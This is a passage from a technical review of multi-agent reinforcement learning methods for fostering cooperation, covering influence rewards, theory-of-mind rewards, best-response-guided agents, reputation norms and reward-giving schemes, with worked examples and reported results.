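The formula contains the partner's action probabilities but not its payoffs. In the example above, the partner learned where to find food from the agent's movement. Suppose the agent instead fires its fining beam across the field half the time, and the partner stays away 90% of the time when it fires and 10% when it doesn't. The probabilities are the same, so the agent again earns 0.37, even though it now drives the partner away from the apples. *Social Influence* acknowledges that an agent may be able to influence others in non-cooperative ways. *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* makes this a central criticism, arguing that the divergence measures how much behaviour changes but not in what way, so it cannot favour changes that raise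 anyone's return. That paper therefore uses value influence, which is positive when an agent helps another and negative when it harms it.

Jaques and colleagues found that other measures of divergence worked about as well, but those measures also compare only probabilities, so switching to one doesn't answer the criticism.

In a small test from the same paper, one agent was trapped in a box, and the other could either release it or keep eating from an endless supply of apples. Ordinary learners never opened the box. Agents with the influence reward opened it in 88% of games, since a free partner can respond to them and a trapped one mostly can't. The most influential action in this game was also a kind one, but that depends on which actions are available. If both agents had started free and one could lock the other in, doing so could also have changed the other's behaviour sharply.

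Jaques and colleagues argue that messages avoid the problem. A listener can ignore a message, and it learns its actions only from extrinsic reward, so it should respond only if the message helps it. In support, they report that agents that were influenced more also earned more, with correlations of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest across 100 combinations of settings and random seeds. Some of this correlation may arise because agents that learn well in general are better at both listening and collecting apples.

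The argument rules out messages that are useless to the listener, but a credible warning that the sender will fire its beam is useful too, because a listener that heeds it avoids a fine of 50. Lying is also possible when agents meet only once. Jaques and colleagues point out that a liar in their experiments would have lost its influence over time because the same agents kept interacting.

The baseline of the influence reward creates another drawback for trust. An agent that its partner can predict perfectly has no influence, because its actions never differ from its average behaviour. Against a tit-for-tat partner, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an agent that always cooperates earns 3 per round and an influence reward of zero. An agent that chooses by coin toss earns only 2.25 per round, but its move completely determines the partner's next one, which gives an influence reward of ln 2 ≈ 0.69.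 If the influence reward has a weight above about 1.1, the coin-tossing agent gets the higher total, even though partners would find it easier to rely on the agent that always cooperates.

Later work also links mutual information to cooperation. In *Emergent cooperation through mutual information maximization*, Cuervo and Alzate (2020) hypothesize that cooperative systems have highly correlated actions. They added mutual information between agents' actions to the training objective and report that it promoted cooperation in a social dilemma. However, actions can also be highly correlated without cooperation, as when two tit-for-tat players keep retaliating against each other.

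*Wanting to be Understood* (2025) gives an agent more reward when its actions shape what the other agent later observes, and when its own actions depend on what it has observed of the other. One version rewards the recent increase in mutual information instead of its level, so two agents cannot keep earning reward from an established routine. Rewarding an agent for being influenced makes it responsive, which rewarding only its influence on the other does not, but it still gives the agent no reason to return kindness.

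### Predicting what others believe

How much an agent relies on a partner depends on what it believes about that partner, so a reward tied to beliefs might seem closer to trust than one tied to actions. In *Theory of Mind as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Oguntola, Campbell and colleagues (2023) reward agents for predicting each other's beliefs. In psychology, theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe, want or intend.

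Neural networks don't normally contain anything labelled as a belief, so Oguntola and colleagues add explicit beliefs to theirs. Part of each agent's network is trained to answer fixed questions about the world, such as whether a door is locked, using the true answers. The rest of what the network extracts from its observations must be statistically independent of these answers, so that the agent can't bypass its stated beliefs when it acts.

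Each agent also predicts the other agents' answers. If a door is locked but agent A thinks it is open, agent B should believe that the door is locked and that A thinks it is open. (The printed example has B's two beliefs the wrong way round.) The intrinsic reward is the average prediction error over all *K* agents, with a minus sign:

$$r_{\text{ToM}} = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \text{error}(\text{predicted belief of } i,\ \text{actual belief of } i), \qquad r = r_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, r_{\text{ToM}}$$

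An agent can raise this reward by becoming a better predictor or by making the others more predictable. Oguntola and colleagues intend both, and they give learning to observe and learning to communicate as examples. But the reward doesn't depend on whether the other agent's belief is true. If a door is locked, an agent can know what its partner believes whether it has told the partner the truth or tricked it into thinking the door is open.

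Cross-entropy, the error measure for yes-or-no beliefs, even penalises the agent less when its partner is confidently wrong than when its partner is unsure. Suppose beliefs are probabilities and the agent predicts them perfectly. Its penalty is still 0.69 if the partner gives each answer a 50% chance, but only 0.20 if the partner is 95% sure of one answer, right or wrong. So if an agent's task gives it a reason to hide the truth from a rival, it earns more reward by misleading the rival than by leaving it unsure.

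Oguntola and colleagues keep rewards from changing the part of the network that outputs an agent's own beliefs, so the agent can't learn to cheat by misreporting them. It can still learn to act in ways that mislead others.

They tested the method in a game of deception. Two "good" agents share a reward for staying close to a target landmark and keeping an adversary away from it. The adversary has to work out which of two landmarks is the target by watching the good agents. The table shows the average reward per game over five training runs.

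| Beliefs the agents predict | Good agents | Adversary |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.89 | −15.32 |
| Only their own | 2.21 | −15.17 |
| Their own, and the good agents also predict others' | 2.76 | −17.78 |
| Their own, and the adversary also predicts others' | 1.64 | −14.01 |

The side with the reward did better, and its opponent did worse. With the reward, the good agents sometimes swapped landmarks during a game, and the adversary moved more decisively. The scores do not show whether the good agents gained by coordinating with each other, by confusing the adversary, or both. The good agents shared a reward from the start, so the experiment did not test whether predicting beliefs helps self-interested agents cooperate.

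The method requires a list of relevant beliefs, the true answer to each, and access to every agent's beliefs during training. After training, the agents need none of this and can play with strangers, including people. A designer who controls all the agents can meet the training requirements in a simulation, but separate owners would have to give one another access to their agents' beliefs.

### Planning for a partner that adapts

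Perera, de Nijs and Garcia (2023) take a different approach to influence in *Learning to cooperate against ensembles of diverse opponents*. Their best-response-guided agents estimate how a perfectly rational partner would respond to their policy and how much reward they could then receive, regardless of what the current partner is like.

The agent calculates this for every situation *s* and action *a*. It takes its current policy and changes it so that it always chooses *a* in *s*. Then it works out two best responses:

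1. The policy that would earn a partner the most against this modified policy.
2. The policy that would earn the agent the most against that partner.

The intrinsic reward for choosing *a* in *s*, written IR, is the return the agent would get from *s* onwards in the second step. The agent then learns from a mix of this and the extrinsic reward *r*:

$$\eta\, r + (1-\eta)\,\frac{\text{IR}}{n}$$

Dividing by *n*, the expected number of rounds, puts the two rewards on the same scale. The weight η is between 0 and 1. If the game continues with probability 0.95 after each round, *n* is 20.

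The table applies this to four whole policies, using payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and a current partner that always defects.

| Agent's policy | Earns now, per round | Partner's best response | Agent could then earn, per round | Mix at η = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 1 | Always defect | 1 | 1 |
| Always cooperate | 0 | Always defect | 1 | 0.5 |
| Tit-for-tat | 0.95 | Always cooperate | 5 | 2.98 |
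| Tit-for-tat, but defect first | 1 | Always cooperate | 5 | 3 |

A naive learner that always defects has no incentive to change here, but the best-response-guided agent can still earn 1 per round while raising its intrinsic reward from 1 to 5 by switching to a policy that reciprocates cooperation.

The algorithm changes the agent's response to one situation at a time. Suppose an agent that otherwise always defects starts to cooperate after rounds in which it defected and its partner cooperated. The partner's best response is now to alternate. It cooperates in one round so that the agent will cooperate in the next, then defects in that round, which earns it an average of about 2.5 per round instead of 1. The agent could earn about 2.95 per round from a partner that alternates, so the change is rewarded. If the agent next learns to cooperate after mutual cooperation too, the partner's best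 response is to cooperate every time, and the intrinsic reward reaches 5.

These two changes turn "always defect" into tit-for-tat with a defecting first move. The first move doesn't affect the intrinsic reward, because a rational partner would cooperate afterwards either way. The choice therefore depends only on the extrinsic reward, and against a partner that currently defects, opening with defection earns 1 instead of 0. The agent needs its partner to cooperate occasionally, if only by accident, or it will never reach the situations in which it has to learn to respond.

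The same calculation protects an agent that always cooperates. Even if its current partner plays tit-for-tat and so cooperates with it, the agent finds that a rational partner would exploit it, and it learns a policy of retaliation before any partner has exploited it.

The 5 in the table is what the agent would earn by always defecting against a partner that always cooperates, so the reward in effect encourages the agent to look for partners it could exploit later. The reward produces reciprocity because a rational partner cooperates only with an agent that makes cooperation worthwhile. If the agent tried to collect the 5 by always defecting, the partner's best response would change and the intrinsic reward would drop back to 1. The agent behaves in a trustworthy way towards cooperators without valuing their welfare, and only to the extent that it expects them to adapt to its behaviour.

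#### What the agents did

Perera and colleagues used a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs printed as 0 for temptation, 1 for mutual cooperation, −5 for mutual defection and −6 for being exploited. The 1 must be −1, because otherwise cooperating with a cooperator would pay more than defecting and there would be no dilemma. With −1, the dilemma is fairly mild because grim trigger sustains cooperation at any discount factor of at least 0.2, whereas payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 require at least 0.5.

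Pairs of best-response-guided agents reached full cooperation from all 100 random starting policies, while pairs of naive learners usually ended in mutual defection. When a best-response-guided agent played with a naive learner, they came close to full cooperation, but the best-response-guided agent received a slightly higher reward than mutual cooperation gives. It usually defected on its first move and punished its partner's defections long enough to keep the partner cooperating.

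Perera and colleagues introduced ten newcomers into a group of 20 best-response-guided agents. The newcomers defected 90% of the time and never learned. They exploited the original agents at first, but the original agents then switched to tit-for-tat, which let them keep cooperating with each other while defecting against the newcomers. Within each match they responded only to the previous round, so they did not need to recognise other agents. LOLA agents cooperated just as reliably in groups of up to five, but each had to model every other agent separately, so their training time grew much faster with group size.

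In one version of the game, mutual cooperation usually leads to a round with larger rewards, and a single defection ends the game. The agents almost entirely stopped exploiting naive partners in this version, because occasional defection no longer increased their total reward.

The results in Coins were weaker. Pairs averaged 10 points per game, out of a possible 25, and about 65% of the coins they took were their own. Naive pairs averaged zero points. To make the calculation possible, Perera and colleagues used a 3 × 3 grid and told the agents how to interpret each other's moves, counting a step towards the other player's coin as defection. The method therefore relies on a hand-written definition of cooperation, whereas Eccles and colleagues tried to learn one from experience.

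The agent doesn't have to observe its partner's policy or identity, but it must know the rules of the game and both players' payoffs. It must also solve two planning problems for every combination of situation and action. That means 20 problems in a prisoner's dilemma with one round of memory, and far too many in a game where agents observe images. Perera and colleagues suggest learning the signal through self-play instead.

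#### Rational partners and partial adoption

A rational partner will tolerate some mistreatment. Aghajohari, Cooijmans and colleagues (2024) encountered this problem in *Best Response Shaping*, using a related method without an intrinsic reward. They train a network, the "detective", to approximate the best response to any policy, and then train the agent to earn as much as possible against the detective. They warn that agents trained against rational opponents learn to exploit the opponents' tolerance and may then fail to cooperate with copies of themselves.

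For example, suppose an agent in the prisoner's dilemma cooperates 70% of the time after its partner cooperates and never after its partner defects. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and a discount factor of 0.95, the partner still does best by always cooperating, which earns it an average of 2.1 per round and the agent 3.6. But if two copies of this agent meet, one soon defects, the other retaliates, and both end up defecting permanently. Aghajohari and colleagues therefore add training against copies of the agent, which they prove is equivalent, in symmetric games, to sharing rewards. The best-response-guided agents cooperated with their copies in the prisoner's dilemma, though they too slightly exploited naive partners.

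Three years after the original work, the same team proposed a different reward based on best responses. In *Hybrid Human-Agent Social Dilemmas in Energy Markets*, Perera, de Nijs and Garcia (2026) study households whose appliances are cheaper to run when others aren't using power. If two households both run them at their preferred time, each pays a congestion cost of 1. If one moves, it pays 1.5 and the other pays nothing, so taking turns would cost each an average of 0.75. An agent gets the intrinsic reward only if it gave up its own best response and costs then fell for itself and the others. It can check this from prices and total demand, without knowing anything about individual households.

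In simulated populations with a continuation probability of 0.51, households with this reward learned to take turns, while those without it kept insisting on their preferred time. When only one of two populations had the reward, both paid less than when neither had it. At low continuation probabilities, however, the population without the reward gained more, because agents with it were more likely to be the first to move.

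## Rewarding an agent for its reputation

Direct reciprocity works only among partners who meet again. In a large population, an agent may never meet the same partner twice, so a partner it cheats gets no chance to retaliate. Under indirect reciprocity, agents help those who have helped others, and a stranger can punish an agent for something it did to somebody else. This requires strangers to see an agent's reputation. Pant and Yu also use the term "reputation", but for a damage score that is private.

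### Norms for assigning a reputation

Research on indirect reciprocity often uses a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent that cooperates loses *c* and its partner gains a larger benefit *b*. With *c* = 1 and *b* = 5, two cooperators get 4 each and two defectors get 0. If one agent defects and the other cooperates, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets −1.

Every agent carries a public label, good or bad. After each encounter, a rule called a social norm sets the agent's new label, based on what the agent did and its partner's label. This gives four possible cases and therefore sixteen possible norms. The table shows the labels that four well-known norms assign.

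| Norm | Cooperates with good | Defects against good | Cooperates with bad | Defects against bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern Judging | good | bad | bad | good |
| Simple Standing | good | bad | good | good |
| Image Score | good | bad | good | bad |
| Shunning | good | bad | bad | bad |

Suppose everyone follows Stern Judging by cooperating with good partners and defecting against bad ones. An agent that defects against a good partner saves 1, but its label turns bad, so its next partner refuses to help and it loses a benefit of 5. Defecting therefore brings no net gain if the discount factor γ is at least 1/5, or in general at least *c*/*b*.

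The norms assign different labels to an agent that refuses to help a defector. Under Image Score, this agent gets a bad label, so it saves 1 now and loses 5 in the next round. A self-interested agent would rather help the defector, so the defector goes unpunished. Stern Judging removes this problem by giving the agent a good label for refusing.

Even under Stern Judging, universal defection remains an equilibrium, because an agent gains nothing from a good label if nobody responds to labels. The labels also have no built-in meaning. If all agents cooperate only with partners labelled "bad", Stern Judging labels them all bad, and they cooperate with each other just as reliably. But if half the population reads the labels one way and half the other, agents cooperate within their own half and defect against the other half.

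### Whether reputation is enough for learners

In *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning*, Anastassacos, García and colleagues (2021) tested whether learners find the cooperative equilibrium when a central authority applies Stern Judging. They trained ten agents with Q-learning, which keeps a table of the estimated return from each action in each situation. Training lasted 10,000 episodes of 200 random encounters each.

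Evolutionary models, in which agents copy others that are doing well, predict at least 70% cooperation when *b* is five times *c*. The Q-learners cooperated hardly more than they did under a norm that labels everyone bad. Even when *b* was ten times *c*, they cooperated only about 40% of the time. Anastassacos and colleagues attribute this partly to partners' erratic behaviour early in training, which makes their labels uninformative.

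Another likely cause is that each agent's table defined the situation by its partner's label alone, without the agent's own. Q-learning moves an estimate towards the current reward plus the discounted value of the next situation. The next partner's label doesn't depend on what the agent has just done, so that second term is the same for both actions. They then differ only in the immediate reward, which is lower for cooperating. An agent that also sees its own label can learn that a good label leads to better treatment.

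In *Reputation As a New Route to Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Chiva Gil (2026) gave agents both labels and found that reputation can work without intrinsic reward. In a population of 500 Q-learners that met at random, cooperation took over under Stern Judging and Simple Standing, while defection took over under Image Score and Shunning. Under both successful norms, once enough agents discriminated between good and bad partners, the rest quickly followed. Reaching this tipping point took fewer discriminating agents under Stern Judging than under Simple Standing.

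Populations also reached the tipping point more easily when the learning algorithm made noisy updates, and when how fast an agent revised its estimate for an action depended on how often it had taken that action. Chiva Gil concludes that reputation systems can be much more effective for learners than earlier work had suggested.

Designers can also choose how often agents see each other's reputations. In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026), an agent sees its partner's reputation only with probability *q* and otherwise treats the partner as good. A bad label therefore lowers its owner's expected payoff in the next round by *qb* instead of *b*, which raises the discount factor needed for cooperation from *c*/*b* to roughly *c*/(*qb*). With a benefit of 5 and a cost of 1, the required discount factor rises from 0.2 to 0.4 if agents see half of all reputations. If they see fewer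 than one in five, no discount factor is high enough.

*Emergence of cooperation* (2026) uses reputation to change how agents learn. Agents with a low reputation rely mostly on their own experience, while those with a high reputation give more weight to information from their neighbours.

### Rewarding an agent for how it would do against itself

Anastassacos and colleagues tried to rescue their learners with an intrinsic reward based on what they call introspection. The agent imagines meeting a copy of itself, and part of its reward is the payoff it would get:

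$$R = (1-\alpha)\,U + \alpha\,S$$

Here *U* is the payoff from the real encounter, *S* is the payoff against the copy, and α is the weight on introspection. (The printed formula has the two weights the other way round, but the text and figures treat a higher α as more introspection.)

The copy has the agent's own label and makes the same choice, so with *b* = 5 and *c* = 1, *S* is 4 if the agent cooperates with partners who share its label and 0 if it defects against them. When a real partner also has that label, cooperating subtracts 1 − α from the agent's reward and adds 4α, so it is better even in the short run when α is above 0.2, or *c*/*b* in general. Anastassacos and colleagues note that α can also be read as making similar agents meet more often, which is known to help cooperation emerge in evolutionary models.

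When the partner has a different label, *S* doesn't depend on how the agent treats that partner. An agent labelled good therefore gets no bonus for helping a defector labelled bad. A fixed bonus for cooperating would reward that help, and *S* avoids this only if the labels are accurate.

With Stern Judging and a benefit five times the cost, cooperation rose with α to at most 75% and then declined. The paper gives the best α as 0.8 in one passage and 0.6 in another. At α = 1, cooperation was close to 50%, because the agents no longer learned from their real encounters. Anastassacos and colleagues attribute the decline to noise in the intrinsic reward.

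Even at the best weight, agents sometimes failed to agree on what the labels meant. Almost 90% of the learned strategies responded to labels, but some agents cooperated with "good" partners and others with "bad" ones. To settle the meaning, the researchers added a few non-learning agents that cooperated only with "good" partners. When these agents made up 20% of the population, the others learned to cooperate without an intrinsic reward. With α = 0.6, 5% was enough for at least 90% cooperation.

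Cooperation was much harder to achieve without a central authority, when a randomly chosen agent judged each encounter and the agents had to learn a norm without any reward for judging well. When half the population consisted of fixed agents, the learners cooperated only 30% of the time. Adding the self-play reward at α = 0.6 raised this to 80%. In about three quarters of cases, the agents settled on Image Score.

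#### When cooperation may be a mistake

*Emergent Cooperation under Uncertain Incentive Alignment* (Orzan, Acar and colleagues, 2024) applied the same reward to agents that don't know whether cooperation is worthwhile. Two agents have four coins each and decide whether to keep them or put them into a common pot. The game multiplies the pot by a factor *f* and splits it equally. Contributing reduces the agents' combined coins if *f* is below 1, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma if *f* is between 1 and 2. Above 2, each contributed coin returns more than one coin to its contributor. The agents trained on values of *f* from 0.5 to 3.5 and observed them with random noise (standard deviation 2).

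The self-play reward had a weight of 90%, and the agent calculated it using the value of *f* that it observed. The table shows how often agents contributed in a population with no fixed agents. The reputation system used Stern Judging, except that labels did not change when *f* was below 1.

| Multiplier *f* | No noise, no aid | Noise, no aid | Noise, reputation | Noise, self-play reward | Noise, both |
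|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| 1.0 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| 1.5 | 0.78 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| 3.5 | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.83 |

The self-play reward nearly doubled contributions when contributing was clearly the best choice. But it more than tripled them at *f* = 0.5, where two contributors end up with two coins each instead of four. An agent playing against a copy of itself does better by contributing whenever *f* appears to be above 1. With this much noise, a true value of 0.5 appears to be above 1 about 40% of the time.

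The experiment provides less evidence about indirect reciprocity than its design suggests. Orzan and colleagues drew two agents from a pool of ten and had them play 200 rounds in a row, so each agent's label soon reflected how it had treated its current partner. This is closer to direct reciprocity and may explain why, without noise, their Q-learners cooperated at *f* = 1.5 with reputation alone. At that value, contributing lowers an agent's payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 3, a less favourable ratio than the one at which Anastassacos and colleagues' learners failed. Orzan and colleagues themselves point to the smaller gap between the payoffs for mutual cooperation and mutual defection.

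### A penalty for contributing less than the group

The self-play reward never mentions reputation. McKee, Hughes and colleagues (2021), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups*, rewarded agents for reputation itself in the five-player game of Cleanup. An agent's reputation is a running count of its recent cleaning, which fades by 3% per step. The intrinsic reward compares the agent's own count, *c*, with the group's average, *c̄*:

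$$r_{\text{intrinsic}} = -\alpha\max(\bar c - c,\,0) - \beta\max(c-\bar c,\,0)$$

The weights varied between agents, with α around 2.7 and β around 0.18. An agent whose count is one below the average loses about 2.7 per step, while an agent whose count is one above it loses about 0.18. The first penalty represents the fear of looking worse than one's peers, and the second represents a dislike of doing other people's work.

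The intrinsic reward has the same form as in inequity aversion, but it compares contributions instead of rewards. Again, nobody is penalized if nobody cleans. Once somebody starts, however, the others are under pressure to clean too. If one agent's count rises from 0 to 1, the average rises to 0.2. That agent then loses about 0.14 per step, and each of the other four loses 0.54.

Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025) describe the same model in a later paper, *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*. They stress that this reward can never be positive, and report that by the end of training it was small compared with the reward from apples. They think it works mainly by encouraging the agents to explore, which lets the group discover the benefits of cleaning.

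#### The comparison with people

McKee and colleagues trained 120 agents for each of two conditions and recruited 120 people to play in both. In the identifiable condition, players had different colours and could see how much each player had recently cleaned. In the anonymous condition, the other players all looked alike, and people saw only their own cleaning record. The agents still received information about others' cleaning, but with a lot of noise added.

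The table shows averages per group. Returns are not comparable between agents and people, because people played longer games in which apples grew faster. The turn-taking score is 0 if one player makes every trip to the river and 1 if all five rotate.

| | Agents, identifiable | Agents, anonymous | People, identifiable | People, anonymous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group return | 604 | 339 | 1,227 | 982 |
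| Steps spent cleaning | 422 | 299 | 396 | 337 |
| Turn-taking score | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.58 |

Agents and people changed in the same direction on every measure. Both also divided the river into separate territories less when they were identifiable. People reported caring more about what others thought of their cleaning when they were identifiable (an average of 4.0 on a seven-point scale) than when they were anonymous (1.8), which supports the idea that concern for reputation affected their behaviour.

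The sizes of the effects match less well, since being identifiable raised the agents' return by 78% and people's by 25%. Anonymous groups of people still earned 80% of what identifiable groups did, although Hughes and colleagues write that anonymity "destroys" human cooperation in this game.

The noise also complicates the comparison between the agents because it affected the penalty as well as what the agents saw. Anonymous agents therefore trained on a less reliable reward, which alone could have made them learn worse. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that other mechanisms might fit the results, and that the model assumes everyone already agrees cleaning is good. The game itself also counts how much each agent cleans, so no agent can earn a reputation through false reports.

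### Learning with Reputation Reward

*Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ren, Yao and colleagues, 2025) introduces Learning with Reputation Reward (LR2), a method in which agents learn how to judge each other while they learn how to act. It drops the assumption that everyone agrees on what counts as good.

Each agent has two policies. The dilemma policy chooses whether to cooperate or defect, based on the reputations of the agent and its neighbours. The evaluation policy then rates each neighbour from 0 (bad) to 1 (good). An agent's reputation *P* is a running average of the ratings its neighbours give it, updated in the same way as the cars' trust scores in Trust-MARL.

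The dilemma policy learns from a reward that combines the agent's payoff *r* with its reputation:

$$r_{\text{total}} = \beta\,r + P\,(1-\beta)\,r$$

At β = 1, the agent is selfish. At lower values, it always keeps a share β of its payoff, and its reputation determines how much of the rest it keeps.

Ren and colleagues used a prisoner's dilemma that pays 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. Suppose β is 0.5, the temptation payoff is 1.37 and the partner cooperates. A defector with a reputation of 0 gets 0.5 × 1.37 = 0.685, while a cooperator with a reputation of 0.75 gets 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.875, so cooperating is better. At β = 0.7, the figures are 0.959 and 0.925, so defecting is better. This comparison assumes that the defector has already lost its reputation. If new ratings have a weight of 10%, a single defection that all neighbours rate at 0 lowers a reputation of 0.75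 only to 0.675, and that round's reward is about 1.15. The slow loss of reputation therefore deters defection only if the agent values later rounds enough.

Mutual defection stays stable because its payoff of 0 remains 0 whatever an agent's reputation. A bad reputation also shrinks losses. If being exploited has a payoff of −0.33, a cooperator with a reputation of 0.75 loses 0.29, but one with a reputation of 0 loses only 0.17. In a game with mostly negative payoffs, this effect would reverse the incentive. For example, subtracting 2 from every payoff leaves the original dilemma unchanged, but under LR2 the defector in the first example would then get −0.315 and the cooperator −0.875.

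#### Learning to judge

The evaluation policy learns after the neighbours have adjusted to its ratings, because the ratings don't affect anyone's behaviour until then. It is meant to earn reward when the agent does better with a particular neighbour than with its neighbours on average. The printed formula sums these differences over all neighbours, which always gives zero, so the program presumably uses each difference separately.

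The agent also incurs a penalty when its rating of a neighbour differs from the ratings given by that neighbour's other neighbours. Ren and colleagues varied the weight of this penalty from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, and a weight of 0.2 consistently produced the most cooperation. A weight of 1 produced the least cooperation at the highest temptation. Apparently, some agreement helps make reputations meaningful, but too much pressure to agree reduces cooperation.

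#### Results on the grid

The main experiments used 400 agents on a square grid, each playing with its four neighbours. The table shows final cooperation levels for agents that saw only their neighbours' past actions, agents that saw reputations but learned from payoffs alone, and agents that used the full method. In the snowdrift game, cooperating is the better reply to a defector.

| Game | Temptation | Payoff when exploited | Past actions only | Reputation visible | LR2 |
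|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.1 | −0.1 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.3 | −0.3 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| Snowdrift | 1.3 | 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Stag hunt | 0.7 | −0.3 | 0.28 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Seeing reputations was enough for agents to cooperate in every game except the harder prisoner's dilemma, where only agents with the reputation reward cooperated. Defection spread at first, while agents were still learning to judge each other. Later they gave defectors ratings close to 0, and clusters of cooperators formed and grew.

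Ren and colleagues credit these clusters with part of the success, but results in the appendix to *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* give reason to doubt this. With four opponents per round, a temptation of 1.37 and β = 0.6, cooperation was 0.15 on the grid and 0.98 in a population without fixed neighbours, where clusters could not form. With eight opponents, cooperation was almost zero in both arrangements.

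Cooperation also depended heavily on β. At a temptation of 1.30, it fell from 0.98 at β = 0.5 to 0.82 at 0.6 and 0.15 at 0.7. The next table compares learned judgements at β = 0.6 with fixed norms on the same grid.

| Way of judging | Temptation 1.30 | 1.33 | 1.35 | 1.37 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned (LR2) | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Image Score | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Simple Standing | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
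| Shunning | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Stern Judging | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Image Score did almost as well as the learned judgements throughout, and Simple Standing did better at the two highest temptations, although the appendix describes the fixed norms as generally worse, particularly in stronger dilemmas. The agents seem to have learned something close to the simple rule that cooperators are good and defectors bad, with the benefit that nobody had to supply it.

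Stern Judging, the best norm in Chiva Gil's experiments, failed completely here, probably because an agent on the grid chooses one action for all four neighbours. If some neighbours have good reputations and others bad, the agent cannot cooperate with the good ones and defect against the bad ones, so it gets a bad reputation under Stern Judging whatever it does.

#### Selfish neighbours and established norms

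LR2 is much less effective when some agents don't have the reward. In the same appendix, replacing 10% of the population with agents that put their own payoffs first cut cooperation from 0.82 to 0.35 at a temptation of 1.30. Replacing 30% eliminated cooperation. This is a problem when agents have separate owners, because a minority of owners who leave the reward out can undermine cooperation among the other agents.

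In *The Reciprocity Gradient*, Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026) tested LR2 in the opposite situation, where a single learner joins a population that already follows a norm. Whenever the best policy required treating partners differently according to their reputation, the LR2 agent learned to treat everyone the same. Three standard algorithms without a reputation reward failed in the same way, so the reward formula is probably not the main cause. Lin and colleagues attribute the failure to the long chain of events between an action and its payoff. The recipient judges the agent, the judgement spreads, and another partner later treats the agent better or worse because of it.

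## Reciprocity without a built-in trust reward

An intrinsic reward for reciprocity or reputation gives an agent a goal besides its own payoff. Some researchers leave the agents selfish and instead let them give each other rewards for good behaviour, or use a trust score to steer an agent's decisions without adding it to the reward. Others study cases in which cooperation fails because agents can't observe which agents helped them, a problem that a stronger social reward may not fix.

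### Agents that can give rewards away

Gifting is the simplest way for one agent to reward another. In *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lupu and Precup (2020) gave ten agents in Harvest an extra action that splits a reward of 1 among all agents within range. They compared three schemes. Under zero-sum gifting, the giver loses the 1 that it gives away. Under the other two, gifts come from a separate budget and don't reduce the giver's own reward. In one, the budget is 40 per game, and in the other, it grows by 1 for every two apples the agent collects.

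Agents with either kind of budget did no better than agents that could not give. All of them learned to strip the orchard, and their returns collapsed between roughly episodes 1,500 and 3,500. They recovered by learning to hit each other with a beam that removes the target for 25 steps, which left few enough harvesters for the orchard to survive. Agents with zero-sum gifting avoided the collapse and reached their best returns nearly 2,000 episodes earlier.

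Generosity explains only part of this. Agents often act at random early in training, so they sometimes give by accident. Under the zero-sum scheme, an accidental gift reduces the giver's reward by 1 whenever another agent is in range, and the giver can avoid the loss by removing its neighbours first. Lupu and Precup think the agents learned to aim the beam for this reason and could already use it well when overharvesting began. When the researchers disabled both giving and the beam in trained agents, every group eventually stripped the orchard. The zero-sum agents became greedy more slowly, which Lupu and Precup take as a sign that gifts had encouraged some restraint.

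By the end of training, agents had almost stopped giving under all three schemes. Each agent did better by accepting gifts and giving none. The agents also could not tell each other apart, so a generous agent had no way to single out those that gave something back.

### Learning what to pay

A selfish agent has a reason to pay others if the payment changes their behaviour in its favour. In the game Escape Room, an agent gets 10 for leaving through a door, but the door opens only while another agent holds a lever, and that agent loses 1 for going to the lever. If the agent at the door pays the other 2, they end up with 8 and 1. Yang, Li and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* that an ordinary learner has trouble discovering the benefit of paying. The benefit usually arrives only several games later, as in other kinds of opponent shaping.

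Their method, Learning to Incentivize Others (LIO), therefore separates paying from acting. Each agent has an ordinary policy and a second network, the incentive function, which sets a payment for each of the other agents based on what they have just done. Training repeats four steps:

1. The agents play a game and receive their extrinsic rewards plus any payments.
2. Each agent updates its policy using that total.
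3. The agents play again with their new policies.
4. Each payer works out how its payments changed the others' policies and how those changes affected its own extrinsic return, then adjusts its incentive function to raise

$$\text{own extrinsic return in the second game} - \alpha \times \text{payments made in the first.}$$

The payer needs to know the others' learning rule and either see their parameters or estimate them from behaviour.

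The prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 shows why payment can work. If you pay your partner slightly more than 2 each time it cooperates, cooperation becomes its dominant strategy, as it would with an unconditional bonus of the same size. You still gain after paying, because your partner's cooperation is worth 3 to you if you cooperate and 4 if you defect. If both players pay, both cooperate, the payments cancel out, and each player gets 3.

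Yang and colleagues proved that two LIO agents with exact gradients converge to mutual cooperation in a simple version of the repeated game. In experiments, LIO agents consistently found the best outcome in Escape Room and a nearly optimal division of labour in Cleanup.

Unlike the owners in the contract Willis and colleagues proposed, LIO agents make no commitment, so an agent can stop rewarding others whenever its incentive function changes.

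#### When the payer stops paying

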